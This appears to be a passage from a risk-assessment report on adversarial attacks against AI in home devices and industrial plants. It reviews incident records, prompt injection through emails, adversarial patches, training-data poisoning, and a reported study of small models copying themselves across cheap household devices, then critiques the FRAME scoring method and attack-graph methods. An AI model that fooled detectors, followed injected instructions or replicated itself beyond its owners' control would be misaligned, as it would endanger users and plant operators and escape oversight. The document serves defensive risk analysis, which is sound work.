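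The evidence for a float switch is still much stronger than the evidence for adversarial training, whose benefits depend on which attack the researchers tested. A designer should therefore put an independent safeguard on every serious danger that a simple measurement can identify, and work on making the model robust mainly against the dangers that remain.

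## How often such attacks happen outside the laboratory

How much a household or industrial plant should spend on these defences depends partly on how often the attacks happen. Researchers have fooled the models in voice assistants, cameras and water treatment plants many times, but there is very little public evidence of criminals or hostile states doing the same.

### What the incident databases record

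The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI systems, mostly from the news. The US non-profit MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI, illustrated with case studies. Some of the case studies are researchers' exercises, so counting them all would overstate the number of real attacks.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined whether attackers use the methods common in research papers. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident caused by an adversarial example, an input finely altered to fool a model. They presented this result in February 2023, almost four years ago. The count also excludes poisoned models and hostile calendar invitations. An assessor who needs a current count has to repeat the search, and should record the date and the definition used.

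Expert opinion has not changed much since. In September 2026, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues wrote in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which drew on 23 experts, that there were still relatively few documented operational incidents. They added that attackers had not yet made large-scale use of attacks optimised against a particular model, although incidents involving language-model agents were becoming more common.

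Any count also depends on how the assessor treats doubtful cases. In 2017, a Burger King television advertisement ended with a question for Google's assistant, and speakers in viewers' homes responded by reading out an encyclopedia entry about a hamburger. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. ATLAS includes a tax fraud in China in which criminals fed fake video of other people's faces to a face-recognition system. All three were deliberate and worked on systems in everyday use, and the first two required no technical skill. But the advertisement and the cones caused no known injuries, and the fraud caused financial losses but had no physical effect.

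### Intrusions that had physical effects

Attackers have repeatedly caused physical effects by other means. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant's control network was not connected to the internet, and the malware most likely arrived on a USB drive, perhaps through a contractor. One version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them while it manipulated the valves around the centrifuges. The replay was false data injection, but it misled conventional controls and human operators instead of a learned detector. Erba and colleagues later used the same replay method against a learned detector.

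In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia moved from the office network to an engineering workstation. From there they put malware, now called Triton, on the safety controllers that shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. Somebody had left the controllers' physical key in the position that permits reprogramming. Engineers blamed a shutdown in June on faulty equipment. In August, a mistake by the intruders caused a similar shutdown, and the investigation uncovered the malware.

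A more recent attack took much less effort. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, and released about 500 extra litres of water per second for four hours before anyone noticed. They used a control panel that was accessible from the internet and probably had a weak password. Nobody was hurt. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

The largest recent case in homes involved spying. In November 2025, South Korean police announced the arrest of four people suspected of breaking into about 120,000 cameras, many with simple passwords, in homes and businesses. In 2024, intruders took over several Ecovacs robot vacuums in the US, shouted abuse through their speakers and used one to chase an owner's dog. The manufacturer blamed reused passwords, although researchers had already found security flaws in the robots.

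None of these intruders had to fool a learned model.

### What practitioners reported in 2022

Victims may keep quiet about attacks, so an anonymous survey can find cases that the databases miss. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning, in at least 26 countries. Twenty-four (17.3 per cent) said someone had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows, but few of their descriptions clearly concerned an attack on a model.

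| What the respondent described | Replies | Share of all 139 |
|---|---|---|
| An attack on a model | 5 | 3.6% |
| A data breach | 6 | 4.3% |
| Another security problem, such as a botnet | 4 | 2.9% |
| Too little to tell | 9 | 6.5% |

Of the five attacks on models, one came from job seekers who spammed a recruitment system to learn what worked. Two were image-recognition errors in driverless vehicles, and the respondents doubted anyone had caused these on purpose. One reply vaguely mentioned systems retrained to give false outputs. In the last case, workers hired to label training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared automation would replace them. Without the two vehicle cases, the share falls to 2.2 per cent.

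Grosse and colleagues asked whether people had ever experienced a circumvention, so this share is not a yearly rate. They recruited through personal contacts and online communities, so the sample wasn't random. Healthcare and IT security were the largest groups, and none of the five replies mentions a home device or an industrial plant. The survey also predates the spread of language models into household assistants, so it is mainly of historical interest.

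### Why attackers might not bother to fool a model

Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the shortage of cases to the effort these attacks take. An attacker who wants to make money, gain access or cause damage will choose the easiest way to do it. Fooling the model is only one possible step, and real products often have other checks that the attacker would also have to pass.

The researchers' evidence comes mainly from phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords. A security company gave them about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades and still worked.

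Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on their own knowledge of phishing. If a study measured effort only in queries, the winner's attack would rank as easier, although a criminal might well prefer the one that was ready sooner. Apruzzese and colleagues also found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's labour.

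*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to models that detect network intrusions. An outsider normally can't see such a model's internal calculations or query it freely, so simple changes to the traffic, made without knowledge of the model, are more practical. The intrusions in Norway and South Korea also fit the argument, because someone who can open a valve with a guessed password has no reason to study the plant's anomaly detector, at least until an alarm interferes with the attack.

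But the argument is about method. Attackers can fool a model without computing gradients, which show what small changes would mislead it most, and the phishing pages got past or confused a detector without them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could also try random changes and keep the best. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove their claim. Attacking a physical device may also take a different amount of effort from phishing, since holding a photograph up to a cheap face-recognition lock is less work than stealing a password.

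### Cheap injections and missed incidents

Indirect prompt injection most clearly weakens the argument that attacks take too much effort, because the attacker writes ordinary sentences and sends them by email. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public warning issued on 5 December, uses "super intelligence" as the US government's new term for AI. It tells organisations that attackers can hide prompts in emails, invoices and customer tickets that AI tools read. It advises them to prevent any such tool from making payments or changing system settings without human validation. The warning does not say how many cases have occurred or mention homes or industrial plants. Ease makes an attempt more likely only if the attacker has something to gain, and stolen emails are usually worth more than control of a stranger's shutters.

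The low count may also reflect poor detection. Interviews with 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) showed that practitioners lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a newer problem, in which an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually and the logs may expire before anyone recognises the attack. EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but doesn't specify that they must record each tool the agent used or each change to its memory.

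Ordinary errors make attacks even harder to recognize. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) gave a small model a list of three devices in his house that it was allowed to control. The model issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. Nobody had attacked it, but an investigator who saw only the command might have suspected an attack. In Saudi Arabia, engineers made the opposite mistake when they blamed the attack's first shutdown on an equipment fault.

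People may notice the harm from an attack even if they don't detect the attack itself. Neighbours, insurers or a safety regulator, for example, would probably learn of a flood or a crushed hand. Deaths and serious injuries are therefore likely to be better recorded than opened shutters, although the records may list them as accidents.

### Attackers who use AI

AI agents can now do some of the work that used to require a skilled intruder. The evidence for this concerns attackers' use of AI, not attacks on the AI in devices. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that on 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking programs with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. These programs work faster and search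 more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run.

The NCSC also said that none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are currently easy to notice because they generate so much traffic, though later tools might be stealthier.

The FBI warns that such campaigns have targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The activity it lists includes guessing passwords and probing login pages, cloud accounts and personnel software, but not tampering with industrial controllers. That is only partly reassuring, since the Triton intruders also started in an office network. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that the FBI did not say which agencies had been targeted, and that CISA had responded to "numerous"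 attacks involving automated AI tools, some of them on infrastructure organisations.

These findings mainly raise the chances of the first two steps from attempt to harm, that somebody attacks and that they gain access. They provide little evidence about the third, whether the attack misleads a model. An AI agent could also help with that step, and a TARA should then no longer assume that the attacker needs rare expertise or months of preparation. So far, though, the agencies describe AI that finds forgotten keys and weak passwords faster. If ordinary intrusion becomes easier, fooling a model may become less attractive by comparison, even as the total danger to the plant rises.

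Zhou and Freeman warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026) that small models might be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Both work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. One model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many individual steps but made mistakes when attempting the whole sequence.

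A stronger model, GLM-5.2, did complete it in a simplified test. Saxton reports that the model reached all eight emulated Android devices in four of five trials. The devices had a debugging connection with no password, so the researchers treat the result as an upper limit. They also ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, at 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second. At that speed, writing 100 words would take nearly six minutes. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double, but even doubling every three days would turn one infected device into about 1,000 in a month.

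Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineering professor at the University of Toronto, told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Hackers’ new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*, that manufacturers secured smart home devices poorly because they seemed to be of little value to attackers. Older worms could spread only to machines with one particular flaw, whereas AI lets malicious software adapt to each device. An intruder could then use the device's computing power or move on to a more important target. Like the NCSC and FBI findings, this concerns gaining access to devices, and such a worm could switch off a heater without deceiving the model that controls it.

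### What probability an assessor can defend

Suppose a new search finds no case of physical harm caused by a fooled model. That would still allow an upper limit to be calculated. Let N be the number of device-years covered (one device used for one year is one device-year), p the yearly probability of harm per device, and q the share of cases that become public. If cases are independent, the chance of finding none is about e^(−pqN). Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, of

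p ≈ 3 / (qN).

The numbers of devices and reporting rates below are invented.

| Devices | Device-years | Share of cases made public | Upper limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants that can operate a home | 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 33,000 |
| The same | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 330 |
| Plants with a learned detector | 50,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,700 |
| The same | 50,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 170 |

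The limit for the assistants varies a hundredfold depending on the reporting rate, which nobody has measured. The cases are also unlikely to be independent, because one person could send the same hostile invitation to a million users. A period without attacks would therefore be weak evidence that none will happen the next day.

Crime figures give a firmer limit for locks. Burglars break into roughly one US household in 100 each year by any method. If one burglary in 100 depended on fooling a model, the yearly probability for a typical home would be one in 10,000, and nothing in the incident record suggests that the share is that high. An assessor can defend a range from almost zero to about one in 10,000. The figure of one in 740 from the invented face-recognition example was far too pessimistic for an ordinary house, though it might suit someone with a determined stalker.

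Burglary figures don't give an upper bound on the rate of remote attacks on an assistant that reads strangers' messages. Nobody knows that rate well enough to give a single value, so an assessor could reasonably use the table's range, from below one in 33,000 to about one in 330, and label it a judgement.

In a plant, an outsider who wants to hide a fault from the detector must first gain access to the readings, so the probability of harm by this route can't exceed the probability of that intrusion. If the plant's security staff estimate the probability of intrusion at 1 per cent per year, the defensible range for the probability of harm is zero to 1 per cent per year. An average across plants would be misleading for a site that a hostile state has reason to attack, since Stuxnet's makers falsified readings when it served their purpose.

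Neither the NCSC nor the FBI gives a rate of increase that an assessor could use in these estimates. The assessor could instead repeat the calculation with intrusions three and ten times as likely, which would raise the plant's upper limit from 1 per cent to 3 and 10 per cent. The burglary limit would change less, because an AI agent still can't physically remove goods from a house. If the plant's owner would buy the same interlock at either 1 or 10 per cent, because it also protects against ordinary faults, they don't need a better estimate before ordering it.

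## FRAME: scoring attacks from published success rates

Real incidents are too rare to establish a success rate for most attacks on models, but researchers have published many rates from experiments. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a method that combines these rates with a system owner's answers to a questionnaire to score each type of attack from 0 to 10. An owner who knows the system but not the research can use the scores to decide which attacks to deal with first. FRAME bases part of its likelihood on measured results, whereas the TARA applied to Gemini relied on scores assessors chose by hand.

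### From a questionnaire to a score

The owner describes the system and chooses an attacker, such as a customer who can submit product reviews. A language model then rewords FRAME's 33 questions to suit the system. Eleven are about how severe various consequences would be, 18 are about security, and four are about the kind of model and data the system uses. FRAME converts the severity and security answers into numbers from 0 to 1.

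Each attack depends on some of 18 feasibility factors, which correspond to the security questions. An evasion attack, for example, may depend on what feedback the attacker gets from the model and how well the system checks its inputs. FRAME multiplies the scores of the factors an attack depends on, so an attack with many requirements usually gets a low result. It then multiplies this result by the ease of tampering with the model's inputs digitally, and separately by the ease of doing so physically.

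The products can differ enormously, so FRAME puts them on a logarithmic scale:

feasibility = (log(F + ε) − min) / (max − min).

F is the product for one attack, and ε is a small number that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms among the attacks considered. If three attacks have products of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, their feasibilities become 1, 0.5 and 0.

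The success rate comes from a dataset of published attacks. FRAME searches for records that match both the attack and the owner's system. If it finds none, it relaxes the criteria step by step and takes an average that gives closer matches more weight. Suppose close matches average 60 per cent and have a weight of 3, while looser matches average 90 per cent and have a weight of 1. The estimate is then (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9) / 4, or 67.5 per cent.

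Multiplying feasibility by success rate gives a likelihood, L, for digital execution and another for physical execution. FRAME combines them and brings in the impact:

likelihood = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical)

score = 10 × likelihood × impact.

FRAME gives some attacks a score of zero regardless of their factors. White-box attacks, for instance, score zero if the owner answers that the attacker lacks complete knowledge of the model. That score could mislead the owner of a camera whose manufacturer used a freely available detector, because the owner may not know that anyone can download the detector.

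### A worked example for a home camera

Suppose a burglar wants a home camera to miss them. They could break into the network and alter the images, or wear a printed patch. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Execution | Feasibility | Success rate | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Physical | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The combined likelihood is 1 − 0.82 × 0.60 = 0.508. The patch works less often than the digital attack but contributes more, because it is much easier to attempt. The formula treats the two attacks as independent and assumes the burglar may use either. For a burglar who would only try a patch, the likelihood is 0.40.

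The owner rates the severity of two consequences at 0.7 and 0.4. FRAME's list links an evasion attack to only one consequence, but this example uses two to show how the formula combines them. The printed formula subtracts each severity from 1 and multiplies the results, giving an impact of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and a risk score of 0.9.

That can't be what Shapira and colleagues intended, since they write that impact increases with the number and severity of the consequences. Subtracting the product from 1 makes the formula behave as they describe.

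| Severity of the two consequences | Impact as printed | Score as printed | Impact, corrected | Score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 4.2 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5.1 |

No corrected version of the paper appears to have come out since August 2025. An owner who followed the printed formula would rank the most harmful attacks last.

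The paper's results suggest that the mistake is only in the text. One evasion attack, in which the attacker learns from the model's decisions, scored 7.48 against both an email filter and a program that ranks product photographs. It scored 5.984, exactly 80 per cent as much, against two programs that rank reviews and products. The simplest explanation is that the likelihood was 0.748 for all four systems, and that the owners rated the severity at 1.0 for the first two and 0.8 for the others. Under the printed formula, they would have had to choose severities of 0 and 0.2, yet they told the researchers that this kind of attack was among the most serious.

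### What a lower score means

An email filter, a photograph ranker and two text rankers are unlikely to be equally easy to fool. The logarithmic scale probably explains part of why their scores are the same, because it always gives the easiest attack on a system a feasibility of 1, however well protected the system is. The success rate must also have been the same for emails, photographs and text, although FRAME is supposed to search for records that match each system.

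The scale also cancels out one of the most important answers for a device in a home, which is how easily an attacker can tamper with the scene. By the printed formulas, FRAME multiplies every attack's physical feasibility by this answer. On a logarithmic scale, this adds the same amount to every attack, and subtracting the minimum removes it. Suppose an owner moves a camera out of a burglar's reach and changes this answer from 0.8 to 0.2. Products of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 would all fall to a quarter of their size, but the feasibilities would still be 1, 0.5 and 0 (apart from a tiny effect of ε), so the score wouldn't show that the camera had become safer.

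FRAME's adjustment for defences has the opposite fault. To account for adversarial training, Shapira and colleagues multiply the old score by the attack's success rate after training. In their example, a score of 6.0 becomes 1.8 when the new success rate is 30 per cent. But the 6.0 already includes the original success rate. If that rate was 60 per cent, training halved it, and the score should fall only to 3.0. With the same original rate, FRAME's method would lower the score from 6.0 to 3.6 even if training had no effect.

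These faults matter less if an owner only wants to rank the attacks on one system, but they make FRAME a poor way to compare two cameras or to measure how much a defence has helped.

### Agreement with experts

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems, none of which operates a lock, a valve or a robot. The systems were the four already mentioned, a program that steers traffic in a mobile network, and one that directs a satellite's communication beams.

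Developers and researchers who worked with each system filled in the questionnaire, then said whether they agreed that the attacks FRAME ranked highest were the most significant risks. They consistently agreed, but FRAME had based the ranking partly on their answers. If a developer says that wrong outputs would be very serious and FRAME then ranks attacks that cause wrong outputs highest, the developer's agreement is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

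Three experts on adversarial attacks also reviewed the results. They read FRAME's output, discussed it as a group and filled in one questionnaire together for each system. They rated overall accuracy from 8 to 10 out of 10, with an average of 9. Because they didn't rank the attacks before seeing FRAME's ranking, it may have influenced them, and their joint ratings don't show how much they disagreed. Nobody attacked the six systems to check whether high-scoring attacks worked better than low-scoring ones, which would have been a much stronger test.

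The experts suggested one useful change, adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because a monitoring system may notice a large number. This could be the most important question for a face-recognition lock that shuts down after three failures.

### The gap between digital and physical attacks

In FRAME's dataset, digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones in every field that had both. Keeping the two rates separate is one of the method's strengths, because an assessor who applied a digital rate to a printed patch would usually overestimate the risk.

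Some adversarial patches lose nearly all their effect when printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), two object detectors had average confidences of 0.96 and 0.98 without a patch. With printed patches in the scene, their confidences were still 0.88 and 0.93, so they continued to detect every object. The same patches lowered confidence further when pasted into the images digitally.

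Printing changes a patch's colours, and the result also depends on the camera and the light. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) compared a digital patch with a simple digital imitation of a physical one. In the same position, the two performed about equally in digital tests, which didn't match real-world observations. More elaborate simulation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) tested camouflage on a 1:18 model car and reports physical success rates of 66 to 73 per cent. It attributes the decline from simulated results mainly to differences between simulated and real scenes.

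Physical success rates aren't always lower than digital ones. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches kept a high success rate after printing, and the patterned glasses tested in 2023 fooled face recognition more often in physical tests than in digital ones. An assessor therefore can't convert a digital rate into a physical one by subtracting a standard amount.

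An attack that works in a physical test on a researcher's model can still fail on a product. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers had first reproduced them on academic models with success rates of 61, 85 and 99 per cent.

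One likely reason is that the cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, and clear it only after passing it. To hide the sign, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, as a burglar's patch may have to work in every frame. When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported level of about 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

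In the invented example, using 6.67 per cent instead of 50 per cent for the patch lowers its likelihood from 0.40 to 0.05 and the corrected risk score from 4.2 to 1.8. But 6.67 per cent is also an average, and few real cars match it. The attacks did nothing in 28 combinations and worked reliably in at least one other, even though the original paper had reported a success rate below 20 per cent for that combination. An owner would learn more from a few trials on the actual product than from either average.

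### Errors and missing failures in the dataset

Shapira and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, to extract the success rates from papers. They checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. This could mean that ten records were entirely wrong, or that all 50 had one wrong detail in five. A wrong publication date would hardly matter, but confusing an attack's success rate with the attacked model's accuracy could cause a 90 per cent success rate to be recorded as 10 per cent. Even if each record was either right or wrong, the true accuracy could be anywhere between about 70 and 90 per cent, because the sample had only 50 records.

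The dataset also covers fields unevenly. Computer vision accounts for 56 per cent of its publications and cybersecurity for 21 per cent. The search terms cover seven fields, including speech, networks and finance, but not industrial control. For a water plant's anomaly detector, FRAME might have to rely on attacks against network traffic or images, which aren't constrained by the physics of a tank.

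The dataset is probably missing many unsuccessful attacks. Researchers have less reason to write up an attack that failed, and Shapira and colleagues included only papers from high-impact conferences and journals, where a failed attack would be hard to publish.

Nobody seems to have measured the bias towards reporting positive results in research on adversarial attacks, but it is large in other fields. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined research that uses machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. In psychology, 96 per cent of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44 per cent of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome, according to *LLMs Have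 Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026).

Suppose ten teams test a patch. It works 80 per cent of the time for five teams and 20 per cent of the time for the other five, so the average is 50 per cent. If all five successful teams publish but only one of the others does, the published average is 70 per cent. In the home-camera example, this would raise the risk score from 4.2 to 5.2.

Even an unbiased average of published success rates could be too low for a skilled attacker, who can pick the best method in the literature and practise it on the same model of camera. The same average would be too high for a burglar who prints the first pattern they find online.

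### Injury has no category of its own

All 11 of FRAME's consequences concern integrity, privacy or availability, the traditional goals of information security. Integrity covers wrong outputs, privacy covers theft of data or the model, and availability covers slow or useless service. None of the 11 is specifically about injury or physical damage.

An owner can consider injury when judging how severe a wrong output would be. But the highest possible answer is 1, and the owners of the email filter and the photograph ranker apparently gave that answer already. A factory camera that fails to stop a vehicle in front of a worker would therefore get the same impact rating as a program that puts a bad photograph in a shop's catalogue. The TARA for Gemini at least rated safety separately. An assessor who uses FRAME for a device with an actuator should report possible injuries next to the score.

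### Whether an attacker would choose the attack

FRAME assumes that an attacker exists and estimates what they could achieve. *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, University of California, Irvine, 2024) instead defines risk as the likelihood that somebody would use a given attack in real life. Its example is a laser attack on a car's sensors that works well in experiments but needs about $10,000 of equipment, which is hard to carry and visible to everyone on the street.

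FRAME reviews 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks and sorts the attacks into eight types. It rates each type on how easy it is to deploy, how hard it is to notice and how little it costs. The rating most favorable to the attacker counts as 1, the middle one as 2/3 and the least favorable as 1/3. The risk of each type is the product of its three ratings.

| Attack | Ease of deployment | Stealth | Low cost | Risk |
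|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image, such as a poster of a person | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light, laser or sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

The ranking is sensible in placing a plain poster, which takes no knowledge of machine learning, above a carefully calculated patch. Attackers in real incidents have mostly used simple methods. But the ratings suit cars and may not suit homes. The laser used to command smart speakers cost about $580, and an attacker could aim it from a building where nobody would see the equipment.

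The scores aren't probabilities, although Chakraborty and Chen write them that way. If they were, a score of 1 would mean that someone is certain to use a printed image. Multiplying probabilities of this kind is also wrong. Suppose 1 per cent of attackers use a certain attack, and its cost, stealth and ease don't affect their choice. The probability given each feature is then 1 per cent, and so is the probability given all three, but multiplying the three gives one in a million.

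Chakraborty and Chen acknowledge that their values are subjective and that a user study is needed to replace them. They identified seven measures but left out four for now, including the success rate, so an attack that never worked could get the highest risk. Multiplying the Irvine score by FRAME's likelihood to fill this gap would count ease of deployment twice. Neither method accounts for whether anybody has a motive to attack a particular house or plant.

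### Expressing the loss in money

A Monte Carlo simulation can assess the risk of an attack by simulating a year thousands of times, each time drawing at random whether the attack happens and, if so, how much it costs. It then reports the average yearly loss and how often the loss is very large. Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks*, applied this approach to a ransomware attack on a machine-learning system and estimated an average loss of about $1.6 million a year, with a possibility of much higher losses.

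The range is more useful than the average. Suppose one plant has ten incidents a year that cost $10,000 each, while another has a 1 per cent chance each year of a $10 million accident. Both lose $100,000 a year on average. But the second plant loses nothing in 99 simulated years out of 100, and the accident in the remaining year may bankrupt its owner. A score from 0 to 10 wouldn't show this difference.

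Running more simulations can't make up for a lack of evidence about the inputs. If the yearly probability of the $10 million accident could be anything from zero to 1 per cent, the average yearly loss could be anything from zero to $100,000. The assessor also has to put a price on injuries or report them separately. If the simulation includes only repairs and lost production, an attack that crushes a worker's hand could look cheaper than one that stops the plant for a day.

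A simpler calculation in money can show whether a more robust model is worth having. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that robust models usually make more ordinary errors. They assume that every attack fools an ordinary model. Ignoring training costs, their equations imply that a robust model breaks even if its accuracy is lower by

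z = c·p·A / (1 − p + c·p),

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and c is how many times more an attack costs than an ordinary error. In their example, the two costs are equal, the ordinary model is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks. The robust model must then be at least 94.05 per cent accurate.

Attacks on a home camera would be far rarer. A camera that checks one image per second makes about 31.5 million checks a year, and a burglar who wears a patch for one minute affects 60 of them. Even if missing the burglar were 1,000 times as harmful per image as an ordinary error, a robust model would be worth using only if it lost no more than 0.18 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need robust models, because attacks are unlikely or because changes outside the model protect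 them better.

The result depends heavily on how harmful an attack is. If the same minute-long attack happened once a year in a factory and could kill someone, an assessor might set c at a million. The robust model would then be worth having even if it lost 62 percentage points of accuracy. But a model that poor would constantly stop the machine or miss workers even without an attack, so the factory would do better to buy a light curtain.

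## Attack graphs and plant simulation: following an attack to physical damage

FRAME scores each type of attack on its own, but an intruder who wants to damage a plant may have to break into a network, alter several readings and get past a safeguard. An attack graph is a diagram of such steps and what each one requires. Assessors use it to estimate which goals an attacker can reach, and can then simulate the plant to estimate how much damage would follow.

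### Facts, rules and goals

To build an attack graph, an assessor starts with facts about the system, such as which computers can connect to each other and which have known flaws. Rules then define what an attacker gains when certain facts are true. Under one rule in MulVAL, an open-source tool that builds these graphs, an attacker can run code on a computer if a program on it accepts network connections, the program has a flaw that an outsider can exploit, and the attacker can connect to it. The attacker's ability to run code there becomes a new fact, which may satisfy the conditions of another rule.

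To evaluate the graph, the assessor assigns each flaw a probability that an attacker can exploit it. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, so the assessor multiplies their probabilities. If two rules lead to the same result, the attacker needs only one of them. For example, if two independent routes into a database each work half the time, the attacker has a 75 per cent chance of getting in (1 − 0.5 × 0.5).

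### Adding machine-learning models to the graph

MulVAL originally treated a model's training data as an ordinary file, although changing that file can alter decisions made on a different computer. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) extended the tool to cover this effect in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. They listed 15 assets that a company typically uses to build and run a model, including the stored data, the training program, the model file and the service that answers queries.

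They also wrote rules for attacks on these assets. Under one rule, an attacker can evade a vulnerable model if they understand its task and can freely submit inputs and see its decisions. A rule for poisoning requires much more. Among other things, the attacker must be able to write to the training data, and the company must keep retraining the model. Many plants retrain their anomaly detectors, so they would meet the last condition.

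The team tried the extension on a small, deliberately vulnerable network and found two ways to make its model give a wrong answer.

| Path | Probability of success | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose as a customer and query the model until an altered input fools it | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Break into the web server, then the database, and poison the training data | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.1 |

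They conclude that the company should block the first path first, but their printed formula contradicts this example. It assigns 0.35 to attacks that perform well and 0.71 to attacks that perform badly, probably because the team copied the values from a formula in which "high" meant high difficulty. The example swaps these values, which makes more sense. With the printed formula, the risks would be 0.201 and 0.203, so poisoning would come first. The values are also fixed scores for "low", "medium" and "high", not measured success rates.

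Bitton and colleagues also scored the severity of each type of attack by having eight experts compare attributes in pairs. For example, the experts judged whether it is harder for an attacker to obtain data similar to the training data or to manipulate what a sensor measures, and by how much. Suppose an expert rates A as three times as hard as B, and B as twice as hard as C. The weights are then in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, or about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If the expert also rates A as only twice as hard as C, the answers conflict. The researchers asked experts to revise their answers when the conflicts exceeded a set limit.

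Agreement between the experts was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the team considers strong. The experts gave the highest severity scores to evasion attacks that need only the model's decisions or similar data, and to copying a model through queries. Poisoning scored fairly low because the attacker must be able to change the training data.

These scores need adjusting for physical devices. The experts considered access to sensor data easy to obtain, and the definition of access includes placing an object in front of a camera. That is easy to do at a front door, but a pressure sensor inside a locked plant is harder to reach. The impact categories are tampering, denial of service and disclosure of information, so the graph ends when the model gives a wrong output. To follow an attack to an injury, an assessor has to add the steps that come after that output.

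### Four steps to a chemical overdose

Suppose an intruder wants a water plant to add too much chlorine without anyone noticing. The plant has an anomaly detector and a hard-wired limit that stops the dosing pump. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder gains a foothold in the plant's network during the year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| From there, the intruder can alter the dosing readings | 0.5 | 0.1 |
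| The detector accepts the false readings | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| The hard-wired limit fails | 0.05 | 0.004 |

The yearly probability of an overdose is 0.004, or one in 250. A more robust detector that accepted only 40 per cent of false readings would halve it to 0.002. With the original detector, removing the hard-wired limit would raise the probability from 0.004 to 0.08.

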